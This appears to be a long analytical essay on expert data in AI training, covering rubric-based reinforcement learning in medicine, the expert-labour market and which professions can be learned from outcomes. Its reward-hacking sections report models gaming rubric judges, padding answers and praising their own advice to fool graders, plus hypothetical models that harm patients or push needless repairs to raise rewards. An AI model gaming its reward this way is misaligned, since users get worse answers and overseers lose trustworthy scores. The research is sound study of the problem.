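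Disagreement between experts limits what a model can learn from a rubric, because where two competent doctors would give opposite verdicts, the reward depends on which view the judge takes. How serious this is depends on why they disagree. Suppose every criterion has a correct verdict, and each physician independently reaches it with probability a. Two physicians then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², so a must be about 0.87 to match the observed agreement rate of 77.5 percent. A perfect judge would therefore agree with any one physician only 87 percent of the time. But the majority of three physicians would be right about 95 percent of the time, so a reward that pooled their verdicts could be more accurate than any one of them. Pooling would not help with mistakes they all share, or where there is no correct verdict.

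Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict individual physicians are explain only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out information, but in only 13.4 percent of cases where the medicine was uncertain, about the same rate as in cases with no uncertainty. Clearer cases would therefore remove some of the disagreement, though ambiguous or missing information accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining variation is real difference of opinion and how much is inconsistency that pooling grades would remove.

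### Higher scores for worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens as training continues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training. Each model in the panel had a macro-F1 of about 0.8 against human experts, close to the agreement among experts in other studies.

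A judge can give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. Both judges sometimes accepted half of a two-part requirement, inferred claims that the answer never made, or gave credit because the answer was on the right topic. In the bicarbonate example, such a judge might credit an answer with giving the safe dose when it only advises caution.

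A rubric can also mislead when the judge applies it correctly. In medicine, the panel compared the model's answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the model from before training on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

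Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were lopsided. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9 percent for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Software had generated these rubrics, but even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, 76 percent of the weight rewards inclusion. The evidence for this explanation is only a correlation, and each training setup ran once. The "rubric-free" judges also had instructions to score conciseness and count false claims, so the result partly reflects a conflict between two written standards, and the judges' standard is closer to what a patient would want.

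*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses physicians' criteria as the independent check. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on medical rubrics, its HealthBench score on the criteria specific to each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria shared across conversations, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both shared criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

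The study traces much of the damage to the weighted sum, which let Answer A make up for a dangerous dose with correct arithmetic. A reminder to drink water can earn as much as a correct decision about whether the patient needs an ambulance, and it's far easier to produce. Cutting the answers' length by 42 percent barely helped. Giving credit for a group of related criteria only when the answer met all of them raised the score on the shared criteria to 34.9, with their wording unchanged. In the bicarbonate example, grouping the formula with the safe dose would cut Answer A's reward from 0.43 to 0.10. Answer B skips the formula, so its reward would also fall, from 0.57 to 0.23, but it would still score higher than Answer A.

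The best version of this grouping reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so the sum can't be the whole problem. A copy of the model trained to imitate example responses supplied with the rubrics scored 66.3 on the shared criteria and also beat the rubric-trained models on HealthBench as a whole. This conflicts with Gunjal and colleagues' poor result for imitation, perhaps because these examples were better. However, imitation lowered the model's GPQA score by 5.1 points, while the standard rubric reward raised it by 3.6. On writing tasks, the comparable measure of quality rose by 16 points with the weighted sum.

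### Better judges and changing criteria

Using a stronger judge is the most direct remedy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But a judge has to grade every attempt, and good ones are expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained with a cheap judge and checked the results with one that cost 20 times as much. On medical questions, scores from the cheap judge climbed to 72 percent, while scores from the expensive judge peaked at 31.2 percent and then declined. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut always earned a reward, raised the average score from the expensive judge late in training from 28.2 to 30.1 percent. In science, that average rose from 50.4 to 57.4 percent, though quality still fell well below its peak.

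Another approach is to revise the rubric as the model changes. At each training step, Rezaei and colleagues had a second model compare the current model's answers with an earlier version's and write new criteria for differences the rubric missed. In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full score as one that doesn't, and the difference shows up only when the two are compared. Other models had learned to praise their own advice as "the most relevant", which often fooled the judge.

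Adding such criteria to human-written rubrics raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, from 46.4 to 55.0 percent. The gain on the experts' science questions was smaller, from 39.2 to 41.5 percent. No expert had to write the new criteria, but that left a model to decide which differences mattered. If that model misses the same flaws as the judge, revising the criteria won't expose them. *CARE* (2026) also updates criteria during training, while *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair them before training. To study such failures under controlled conditions, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges known biases and observed when models began to exploit them.

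### One standard for many attempts

Rubrics can save experts a lot of time. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model went through 12,519 questions five times and gave 16 answers per question each time, or about a million answers in all. At five minutes per answer, human raters would have needed more than 80,000 hours. An expert can write a question's rubric once, and the judge can apply it to all 80 answers.

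One rubric can't serve a whole field. Gunjal and colleagues found that applying the same general criteria to every question, such as whether the response is concise, worked worse than writing a rubric for each question. The experiments on reward hacking also show that someone must keep checking the answers by other means, because the rubric score can rise while the answers get worse. Experts therefore spend less time doing the work and more time specifying and checking it. This takes a different skill, and a good doctor may not be good at anticipating how a model could satisfy the wording of a criterion without doing what it means.

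In one side experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues showed the untrained medical model the criteria before it answered. By the panel's count, it then earned 75 percent of the possible reward, more than the trained model ever earned without seeing the criteria. The untrained model could already do most of what the rubrics required, but it needed the criteria to identify what each case called for. Much of a rubric's value may therefore lie in showing the model what experts care about rather than in teaching it medicine.

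### Surpassing the people who wrote the rubric

Models have already outscored physicians on medical rubrics. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored them on HealthBench by April 2025. GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored 59.0 on a harder successor, HealthBench Professional, while physicians' written responses scored 43.7. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* reports that the physicians had unlimited time and internet access, and that OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own models. These scores are weak evidence that the models practice better medicine, because a physician's short, sound reply can lose points for what it leaves out.

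A rubric-trained model could still apply physicians' combined standard more consistently than they do, because they get tired and overlook things they would recognize as important. But the model can't learn from the reward that the standard is wrong. Suppose a trial showed that the man with acidic blood should get 250 milliequivalents at first, not 150. A model that had worked this out would lose a third of the available reward under the four criteria in the table until somebody rewrote the rubric. Silver and Sutton attribute this cap to human raters, and writing down the raters' opinions doesn't remove it.

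Researchers could test whether such a model can outperform the experts by using old hospital cases in which later tests established the diagnosis. Physicians would write rubrics for several thousand cases without knowing the diagnosis, and a model would train on them. The same physicians, the trained model and an untrained copy would then diagnose new cases. The untrained copy would have the physicians' general guidance in its instructions, so that comparing the two models would show what training added beyond that guidance. Researchers would score every diagnosis against the later test results, without using a rubric or model judge.

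The most informative new cases would be those where the same physicians' rubrics would have favored the wrong diagnosis. If the trained model beat the physicians overall but repeated their mistakes in these cases, it would have surpassed them only in consistency. If it also got more of these cases right than the untrained copy did, it would have learned something the physicians had not written down.

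## Whether AI developers are buying less expert work

Developers pay the physicians who write their rubrics, so their spending is another measure of how much they still need experts. The companies that supply experts have grown quickly since DeepSeek described R1-Zero in January 2025. Spending on experts should have fallen over that period if verifiable rewards had removed the need for them.

### A growing bill

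Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals to train and test AI models. In July 2026, The Information reported, based on Mercor's financial documents, that the company took in $614 million in the first half of the year, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of that came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Its main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) adds that about two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors. Model developers therefore paid Mercor about $560 million in six months, and its contractors received about $410 million.

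More recent figures come from the company or from outside estimates. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) quotes chief executive Brendan Foody as saying that annualized revenue (usually one month's revenue times 12) passed $2 billion in June. Sacra's *Mercor* estimates that it rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion at the end of October 2026. Foody's figure, which works out to about $167 million for June, is consistent with the documents. Revenue rising to that level from $63 million a month would average roughly the $102 million a month that the documents imply.

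In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Part of the money went to buying shares from employees (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). The valuation reflects what investors expect, so it is poor evidence of what developers spend now. For example, a Chinese company valued at $1 billion had only $30 million in orders (The Information, *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation*).

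Mercor's competitors are also large. *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* (Palazzolo and Weinberg, 2025) reported that Surge AI had overtaken Scale AI without any investors. TBPN Digest (2025) gives both companies' revenue for 2024, and *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives Surge's for 2025. Handshake, a job site for students, began selling expert work to AI developers more recently. Its chief executive, Garrett Lord, said on a podcast that this business had grown from nothing to about $1 billion in little more than a year, with 60 to 70 percent going to the experts, according to *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (Huxiu, 2026).

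| Company | Period | Revenue | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | Press reports |
| Surge AI | 2024 | Over $1 billion | Press reports |
| Surge AI | 2025 | $1.4 billion | Press report |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $360 million | Calculated from the reported growth |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | Financial documents seen by reporters |
| Handshake's AI business | Year to August 2026, roughly | About $1 billion | Chief executive's statement |

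Some of Mercor's growth may be business that Scale lost. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale for $14.3 billion in 2025, and AllMind AI reports that Google and OpenAI, which compete with Meta, stopped buying from Scale. But Surge and Handshake grew too, so customers switching suppliers can't explain the whole increase.

These are gross figures, which include the money passed on to contractors. In *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, Dina (2026) treats this as a reason for investors to be careful. But gross revenue is the better measure of demand, because it is what customers paid.

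Pay varies a lot by profession. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120. Sacra puts Mercor's average pay above $85 an hour, based on earlier disclosures.

*The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story in The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. At $85 an hour, that would buy about 47,000 hours of work a day, the equivalent of about 8,000 full-time workers. The average contractor would work about 11 hours a week, so this is probably a side job for most of them.

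### From rating answers to building tasks

No developer or supplier publishes how this money divides among traces, ratings, tasks and other expert input, but descriptions of the work suggest that the mix has changed. In 2025, when Mercor's annualized revenue was $100 million, The Information described its experts as rating a model's answers or teaching it a better approach. Teaching a better approach is close to providing an expert trace.

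Lord describes a different kind of job in 2026. If a developer finds that its model can't handle some task in the oil and gas industry, for example, Handshake looks for people who have done that work, reproduces the files and software they use, and has them design tasks and grading standards. The model then practices with the copied files and software. Lord says that AI has advanced faster in programming partly because programmers left a public record of their work that a computer can check. A petroleum engineer who combines well measurements, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next leaves almost no public record.

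Surge has moved in the same direction. According to AI Engineer, it built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 mathematics problems, for OpenAI, and now has CoreCraft, a simulated customer-support organization where models can practice. Experts also still rate answers. 茄子 says Mercor's lawyers, doctors and writers judge what models produce, and Riley reports that Mercor builds custom tests for companies that want to know whether an AI system can do a particular job. Developers and their customers would need these final checks even if training used no expert data.

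### The market for simulated workplaces

A training environment is a simulated workplace with built-in checks. For example, a model might use a copy of Excel to make a table of revenue by region, which a grader then compares with a reference solution. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy environments and found that prices varied widely.

| Purchase | Typical price |
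|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Accurate copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000; rarely, $20,000 |
| Exclusive use by one developer | Four to five times the ordinary price |

The roughly 88,000 tasks used to train R1-Zero would have cost between $18 million and $176 million at $200 to $2,000 each, but most of them already existed. There are few ready-made collections of office tasks, so developers who want to train a model to do office work have to pay people to write them.

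The size of this market is uncertain. The most quoted figure is the $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 report. Wing VC, an investment firm, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year, and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even $90 million growing fivefold would come to $450 million, less than half of the $1 billion figure.

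Companies that sell expert work are buying into the market for training environments. In July 2026, Mercor acquired Deeptune, which had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI systems to practice on. Dina notes that Foody had already invested in Deeptune personally, so the purchase is weaker evidence of the startup's value than one by an unconnected buyer would be. Shao (2026) reports in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* that the Paris startup says it passed that mark by licensing companies' data and building environments. Licensed records could replace some hired experts, but many of those records would still be expert data, produced by employees during their ordinary work.

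Environments need engineers to build the software and people who know the job to write good tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is hard. A researcher worried that contractors might be using language models to do the work. If so, developers would be paying expert rates for another model's output, and total spending would overstate the human contribution.

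### Dependence, expansion or one-off work

Rising spending may mean that AI still depends on experts. The buyers include the companies that know most about reinforcement learning, and they would save hundreds of millions of dollars a year if verifiers made experts unnecessary. Programming is the most telling case because it has good automatic checks, yet Barber and Denain found that it remained a major source of demand. A program can pass these checks and still be badly designed. Developers have also begun to ask for environments that reproduce an engineer's whole working day, including the tools for planning and discussing changes, apparently because they already have verifiers for smaller coding tasks.

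Total spending could also rise while spending in each existing field falls. Suppose a developer spends $20 million on each of five fields in one year, or $100 million altogether. The next year it spends $8 million on each of those and $20 million on each of ten new ones. The total rises to $240 million, although spending in each original field falls by 60 percent. A little evidence fits this pattern. One person told Barber and Denain that "math might be shrinking", while others expected rapid growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

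Much of the work may also be needed only once. Huxiu points out that Handshake loses some future business with each skill it helps teach. Lord answers that every better model needs harder tasks. The way models learn supports him, at least for now. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one said that a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. Developers therefore need new tasks as a model improves. But writing them doesn't always require an expert, since a model may learn to write harder ones, and Handshake is developing automated graders to reduce its reliance on people.

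Foody, whose company Mercor sells specialized knowledge, writes that demand for it "compounds" as models improve. Mercor's forecasts are more ambiguous. The company expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, to rise from 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 56 percent in 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with about 67 now, but their total pay would still increase if revenue grew by more than about half. Mercor also expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, which could happen without developers buying less if revenue from other customers grew faster.

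Suppliers' revenue could fall without developers needing fewer experts. Barber and Denain report that developers are doing more of this work in-house, partly to avoid suppliers' margins and partly to keep their training plans secret. The figures so far show that developers still pay for experts as they enter new fields. Continued demand in programming is a reason to doubt that the need disappears once a field has a verifier. However, nobody has published spending by field, which would show how quickly the need declines.

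### Experts and computing power

Spending on experts is small compared with spending on computing. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. The latest annual figures for Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Scale, some of them two years old, add up to about $6.3 billion, or 7 percent of the two developers' combined $90 billion.

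That percentage is only a rough guide. The four suppliers have other customers, and developers also hire experts directly. Much of the computing serves users instead of training models. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026, well under half of its total. Company accounts don't help much either. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The remaining $2.9 billion in the estimate covers staff and everything else, with no separate figure for expert data.

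For a single task, the two costs are much closer. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, which builds environments, that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. If the task costs $200 to $2,000, human work accounts for 8 to 45 percent of the combined cost. A badly written task can waste all the computing spent on it, so developers have reason to pay for good tasks even when cheaper ones are available.

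If spending on experts grew much more slowly than spending on computing, each hour of expert work would support more training. The evidence that this is happening is mixed. Epoch AI finds that computing expenses are growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Surge's revenue grew by at most 40 percent in 2025, but Mercor's annualized revenue, by Sacra's estimate, nearly quadrupled in the first ten months of 2026.

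### Following one field over time

To show whether experts are becoming less necessary, developers would have to publish how many expert hours they use in each field every year, including hours worked by their own employees. Hours would be a better measure than dollars because an attorney can cost more than three times as much as a software engineer. Each field's figures should start when the developer begins serious training in it, so that new fields don't hide a decline in old ones.

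Suppose a developer used 100,000 hours of lawyers' time in its first year of legal training, 40,000 in its second and 10,000 in its third. If its models kept improving on new legal work graded by outside lawyers, most of the early work would have been needed only once. If the hours stayed near 100,000 and the models stopped improving whenever the developer cut them, legal training would still depend on lawyers. A fall in hours without further improvement would be harder to interpret, because the developer might have lost interest in law.

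The hours should also be divided by kind of work. Lawyers might stop writing example answers but spend just as long writing tasks and rubrics, so the developer would need a different kind of work from them but just as much of it. If the only hours left were for testing finished models, training itself would no longer need new expert work. But if the developer had to hire lawyers again after a major change in the law, to write tasks about the new rules, its independence would have been only temporary.

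## Which professions can be learned from outcomes

A developer could stop hiring lawyers to train its models if the models could learn legal work from its results alone. Silver and Sutton expect learning from results to replace learning from experts in most fields, but some professions' results are much easier to learn from than others'. Three properties matter most: the cost of checking a result, the delay before anyone knows it, and its contestability, which is how far competent people still disagree about whether the outcome was good once all the facts are in. The result of a chess game costs little to check, is known when the game ends, and is not open to dispute. Advice on preventing heart disease has a very long delay but low contestability. A history book is highly contestable as soon as it is published.

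### When experience teaches people

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is plentiful and accurate, from wicked ones, where it is missing or misleading. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of an early 20th-century New York physician known for diagnosing typhoid in its first stages. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his diagnoses always proved right because his unwashed hands spread the disease. A model rewarded for correct diagnoses could also get a perfect score by learning to infect patients with the disease it diagnoses.

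Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein its successes. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop reliable intuition only if their work has regular links between what they can observe and what happens next, and if they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those links. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe this as the consensus since the 1990s. Nurses in intensive care for newborns, for example, could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests did. At first they couldn't explain how, and some of the signs they relied on weren't in the medical literature. A model with the babies' records and later test results could look for the same signs without a nurse to describe them.

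Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that experts' performance depends on the task. As Kahneman and Klein summarize his review, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts had real skill, while experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts performed poorly. This weakens the case for expert data in some of the fields where outcomes are hardest to use. If psychiatrists seldom find out whether their predictions came true, a model trained on their ratings may learn what psychiatrists believe without getting better at prediction.

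Software can sometimes learn from results that people learn little from. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgments with those of formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Formulas can find weak patterns in many records and apply them consistently. They need many similar cases, a measurable result and fairly stable conditions. Personal loans meet these requirements, and formulas have largely replaced loan officers' judgment.

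Customers have trouble learning from results too. Darby and Karni (*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for purchases whose quality buyers have to take on trust. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts these with experience goods such as wine, whose quality buyers learn by drinking it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) note that people who pay for expert services often can't judge them even afterward. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs, the owner doesn't know whether the old part would have lasted another year. Training a car-repair adviser on the reports of user satisfaction that Silver and Sutton propose could therefore teach it to recommend unnecessary work.

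In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task's solutions are to verify, the easier it is to train AI on that task. He lists five helpful properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions by quality. Some ideas are far easier to propose than to check, such as a diet of bison and broccoli, which would take years to test. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the tests researchers have set for it. But he points out that tests without quick, reliable checks rarely become popular, so this is weak evidence about work that is hard to check.

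### How many results it takes

Cost and delay matter more when each result depends partly on luck. Suppose a law firm's usual approach wins 70 percent of cases and a new one wins 75 percent. To tell them apart reliably, the firm would have to try each approach on about n cases:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent if the approaches are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 75 and 70 percent, this comes to 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 cases per approach. Detecting an improvement from 50 to 90 percent would take only 17 per approach. Reinforcement learning can combine weak signals from many attempts without running a statistical test before each update, but the results it learns from are just as noisy,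 and it has far more than two options to compare.

The table shows what it would take to get 1,250 results for each of two methods in three kinds of work. The programming figures are based on an assumed 15 minutes and $2 of computing per attempt, with 32 attempts running at once. The lawsuit figures are based on an assumed two years and $100,000 per case.

| | Programming task | Breast cancer screening | Lawsuit |
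|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The code passes its tests | Screening finds a cancer that is there | The client wins |
| Cases for both methods | 2,500 attempts | 2,500 cancers, among about 340,000 women | 2,500 lawsuits |
| Cost | $5,000 | About £5.7 million, plus the screening itself | $250 million |
| Time | About 20 hours | About seven years | Two years, if every case could start at once |

Setting up the programming tasks also takes up to several hours for a standard set of 500, according to Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified*. Screening needs so many women because few have cancer. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, doctors diagnosed 775 cancers (7.3 per 1,000 women) at screening or in the following two years. The seven-year estimate assumes recruitment at that trial's pace and two years of follow-up. The cost estimate comes from EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening.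 The University of Warwick gives its planned size as 660,000 women, and the UK government's *World-leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched* puts its public funding at £11 million, or about £17 per woman.

Another advantage of programming is that both methods can attempt the same tasks. If one method succeeds and the other fails on 15 percent of tasks, and the overall difference is still five points, about 470 tasks would be enough, because the tasks on which both succeed or both fail no longer add noise.

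### Only the chosen action has a result

Nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, or try the same lawsuit with two strategies. Hogarth and colleagues describe an employer who selects staff by a test. The employer sees how people with high scores perform, but not how the rejected candidates would have done. If the new staff also get excellent mentors, the test will look better than it is. Similarly, a manager who drops a new process after an unlucky start never learns whether it would have worked. In R1-Zero's training, GRPO largely avoided these problems by comparing 16 attempts at the same question.

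In medicine, the usual remedy is to assign people to treatments at random. This shows the average difference between treatments, but not what would have happened to a particular patient. Another remedy is to have the model predict instead of act. Researchers can score any number of forecasts against one storm because a forecast doesn't affect the storm. Similarly, they can use a court's ruling to score any number of predictions about who would win, but only the one strategy that each lawyer used.

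### Software

Programmers can check code quickly and easily with tests, but code that passes them can still be bad. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 265 AI-written changes that had passed automated tests and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they approved only 68 percent of the human-written ones. METR therefore treated 68 percent as full marks, so a model with an approval rate of 34 percent would score 50. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of these only had poor style, but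 others broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the problem.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one specific change, and such tests can reject a different solution that works. METR's maintainers found this in only one of the 27 problems they checked for it.

The models in METR's study date from 2024 and 2025. They had one attempt each and couldn't respond to reviewers. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of the faults. Models have since improved so much on these tests that Vals AI lists a top score of 97 percent on *SWE-bench Verified* and has stopped running the tests on new models. That score doesn't measure how many of the newer solutions a maintainer would accept.

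The maintainers' reluctance to approve human code suggests that what counts as good code is somewhat open to dispute. But on average they judged the human changes to be about 90 percent of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches. Code quality can be measured by how long later programmers take to change the code. That can take years to learn and depends on who makes the changes, so projects rely on an experienced reviewer's opinion instead.

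### Radiology

Breast screening outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, but they can still settle questions when someone pays for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from the Swedish trial, which compared two ways of reading mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's images, as is standard in Europe. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers that doctors diagnosed at screening or in the next two years, compared with 73.8 percent without it. The rate of false alarms was about the same.

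Even this result needs interpreting. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports raw counts in which screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it (338 against 262). Yet the AI group had only 11 fewer cancers in the two years after screening (82 against 93). Chance may explain part of the gap, but some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and a few might never have caused any harm. Doctors who agree on every diagnosis can still disagree about how much good it does to find a cancer that would never have caused harm.

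Cancers that appear between screenings are a better guide to whether patients benefit, because they are often more aggressive or advanced. They were 12 percent less common with AI, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Confirming it would take about 590,000 women in each group, by the same formula as before. Showing an effect on deaths would take even longer.

Training on such results can be much quicker than testing with them, because hospitals have old mammograms and records of what happened to the patients. A model that learns from these doesn't have to copy a radiologist's opinion of the image, though it still depends on the doctors who diagnosed the cancers. The trial's AI system was developed using more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. At least one radiologist still read every woman's images, so the trial shows that AI improves screening and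 saves work, but not that it can screen alone.

### Litigation

The US Department of Labor lists 22 tasks for lawyers. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives six of them as examples, including analyzing the probable outcomes of cases. A model could learn that task from results, since courts publish many rulings and each can be used to score a prediction. Deciding whether to sue or settle is much harder to learn this way, because a case shows the result of only one choice and may take years.

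The published record is also incomplete because parties often keep settlements confidential. A model would learn mostly from disputes that went to court, much as Hogarth's employer learns only from the people it hired. Court results are also noisy. Kahneman and Klein report that anchoring, in which people's estimates move toward a number they have just heard, has large effects in courtrooms. A model rewarded for the damages it won might therefore learn to open with an absurdly high demand. Other lawyers might call this bad practice even if it pleased the client.

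Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010) argue in *Expertise of Court Judges* for assessing experts by the specific tasks they do rather than by general characteristics. In law, this means a model might soon predict rulings better than most lawyers without learning from any lawyer's advice, but still need lawyers' help to decide what a client should do.

### Teaching

A teacher can find out in minutes whether a child has learned to multiply fractions, but it takes years to find out whether the child still remembers how, enjoys mathematics, or got a better job because of it. The Tes article *Is your classroom a ‘wicked’ learning environment?* reports that Dylan Wiliam, an emeritus professor of educational assessment, applies Hogarth's terms to classrooms when discussing whether research results replicate there.

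Pupils in the same class also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated pupils, because they share a teacher and a room and influence one another. If classes have 25 pupils and the correlation between classmates' results is 0.1, a study needs 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, times as many pupils. Telling a 75 percent pass rate from 70 percent would then take about 4,250 pupils per method, or 170 classes.

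A computer tutor that works with each child separately doesn't have this problem. It can give different explanations to children at random and see which ones lead to correct answers the next day. For a narrow skill, this could replace much of a teacher's judgment about how to explain it. But parents and teachers disagree about how much time children should spend on fractions and how much on music, and test results can't settle that.

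### Economic policy

Economic policy does badly on all three properties. A government that cuts taxes in a recession never sees what would have happened without the cut. A country that has a recession every eight years would take 10,000 years to have 1,250 of them. Forty similar countries would have that many in 250 years, but by then their economies would have changed so much that the early results would be of little use. Even with perfect information, economists could disagree about whether slightly lower unemployment was worth slightly higher inflation.

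Expert judgment may be a poor substitute for outcomes in long-term political forecasting. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of forecasts of strategic and economic events, which found that highly educated experts made no better long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is impossible because history is too complex to forecast that far ahead. A model trained on these experts' forecasts would learn little about the future, and one trained on the outcomes might do no better.

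Narrower economic questions are more promising, although learning to answer them would not teach a model to run a whole economy. Developers can score short-term forecasts against the growth figures that statistical agencies publish every quarter, and a government can measure the effect of a job-training program by offering it to a random half of its applicants.

### Fifteen occupations compared

The ratings in this table are editorial judgments, not measurements or published findings. Each rating concerns one main outcome. The cost of checking a result is low if it is under about $10, medium up to $1,000, and high above that. A delay is short if it lasts up to a week, medium up to a year, and long beyond that.

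| Occupation and outcome | Cost | Delay | Contestability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising buyer: sales | Low | Short | Low | Companies can show different ads to random groups |
| Weather forecaster: a storm's path | Low | Short | Low | Satellites record it anyway |
| Software developer: a good program | Low | Short | Medium | Tests are quick, but reviewers disagree about design |
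| Accountant: accurate accounts | Medium | Short | Low | A colleague can check the figures against receipts |
| Emergency physician: survival | Low | Medium | Low | Hospitals record it, though sicker patients do worse under any doctor |
| Loan officer: repayment | Low | Long | Low | Banks record it, but rejected applicants have no result |
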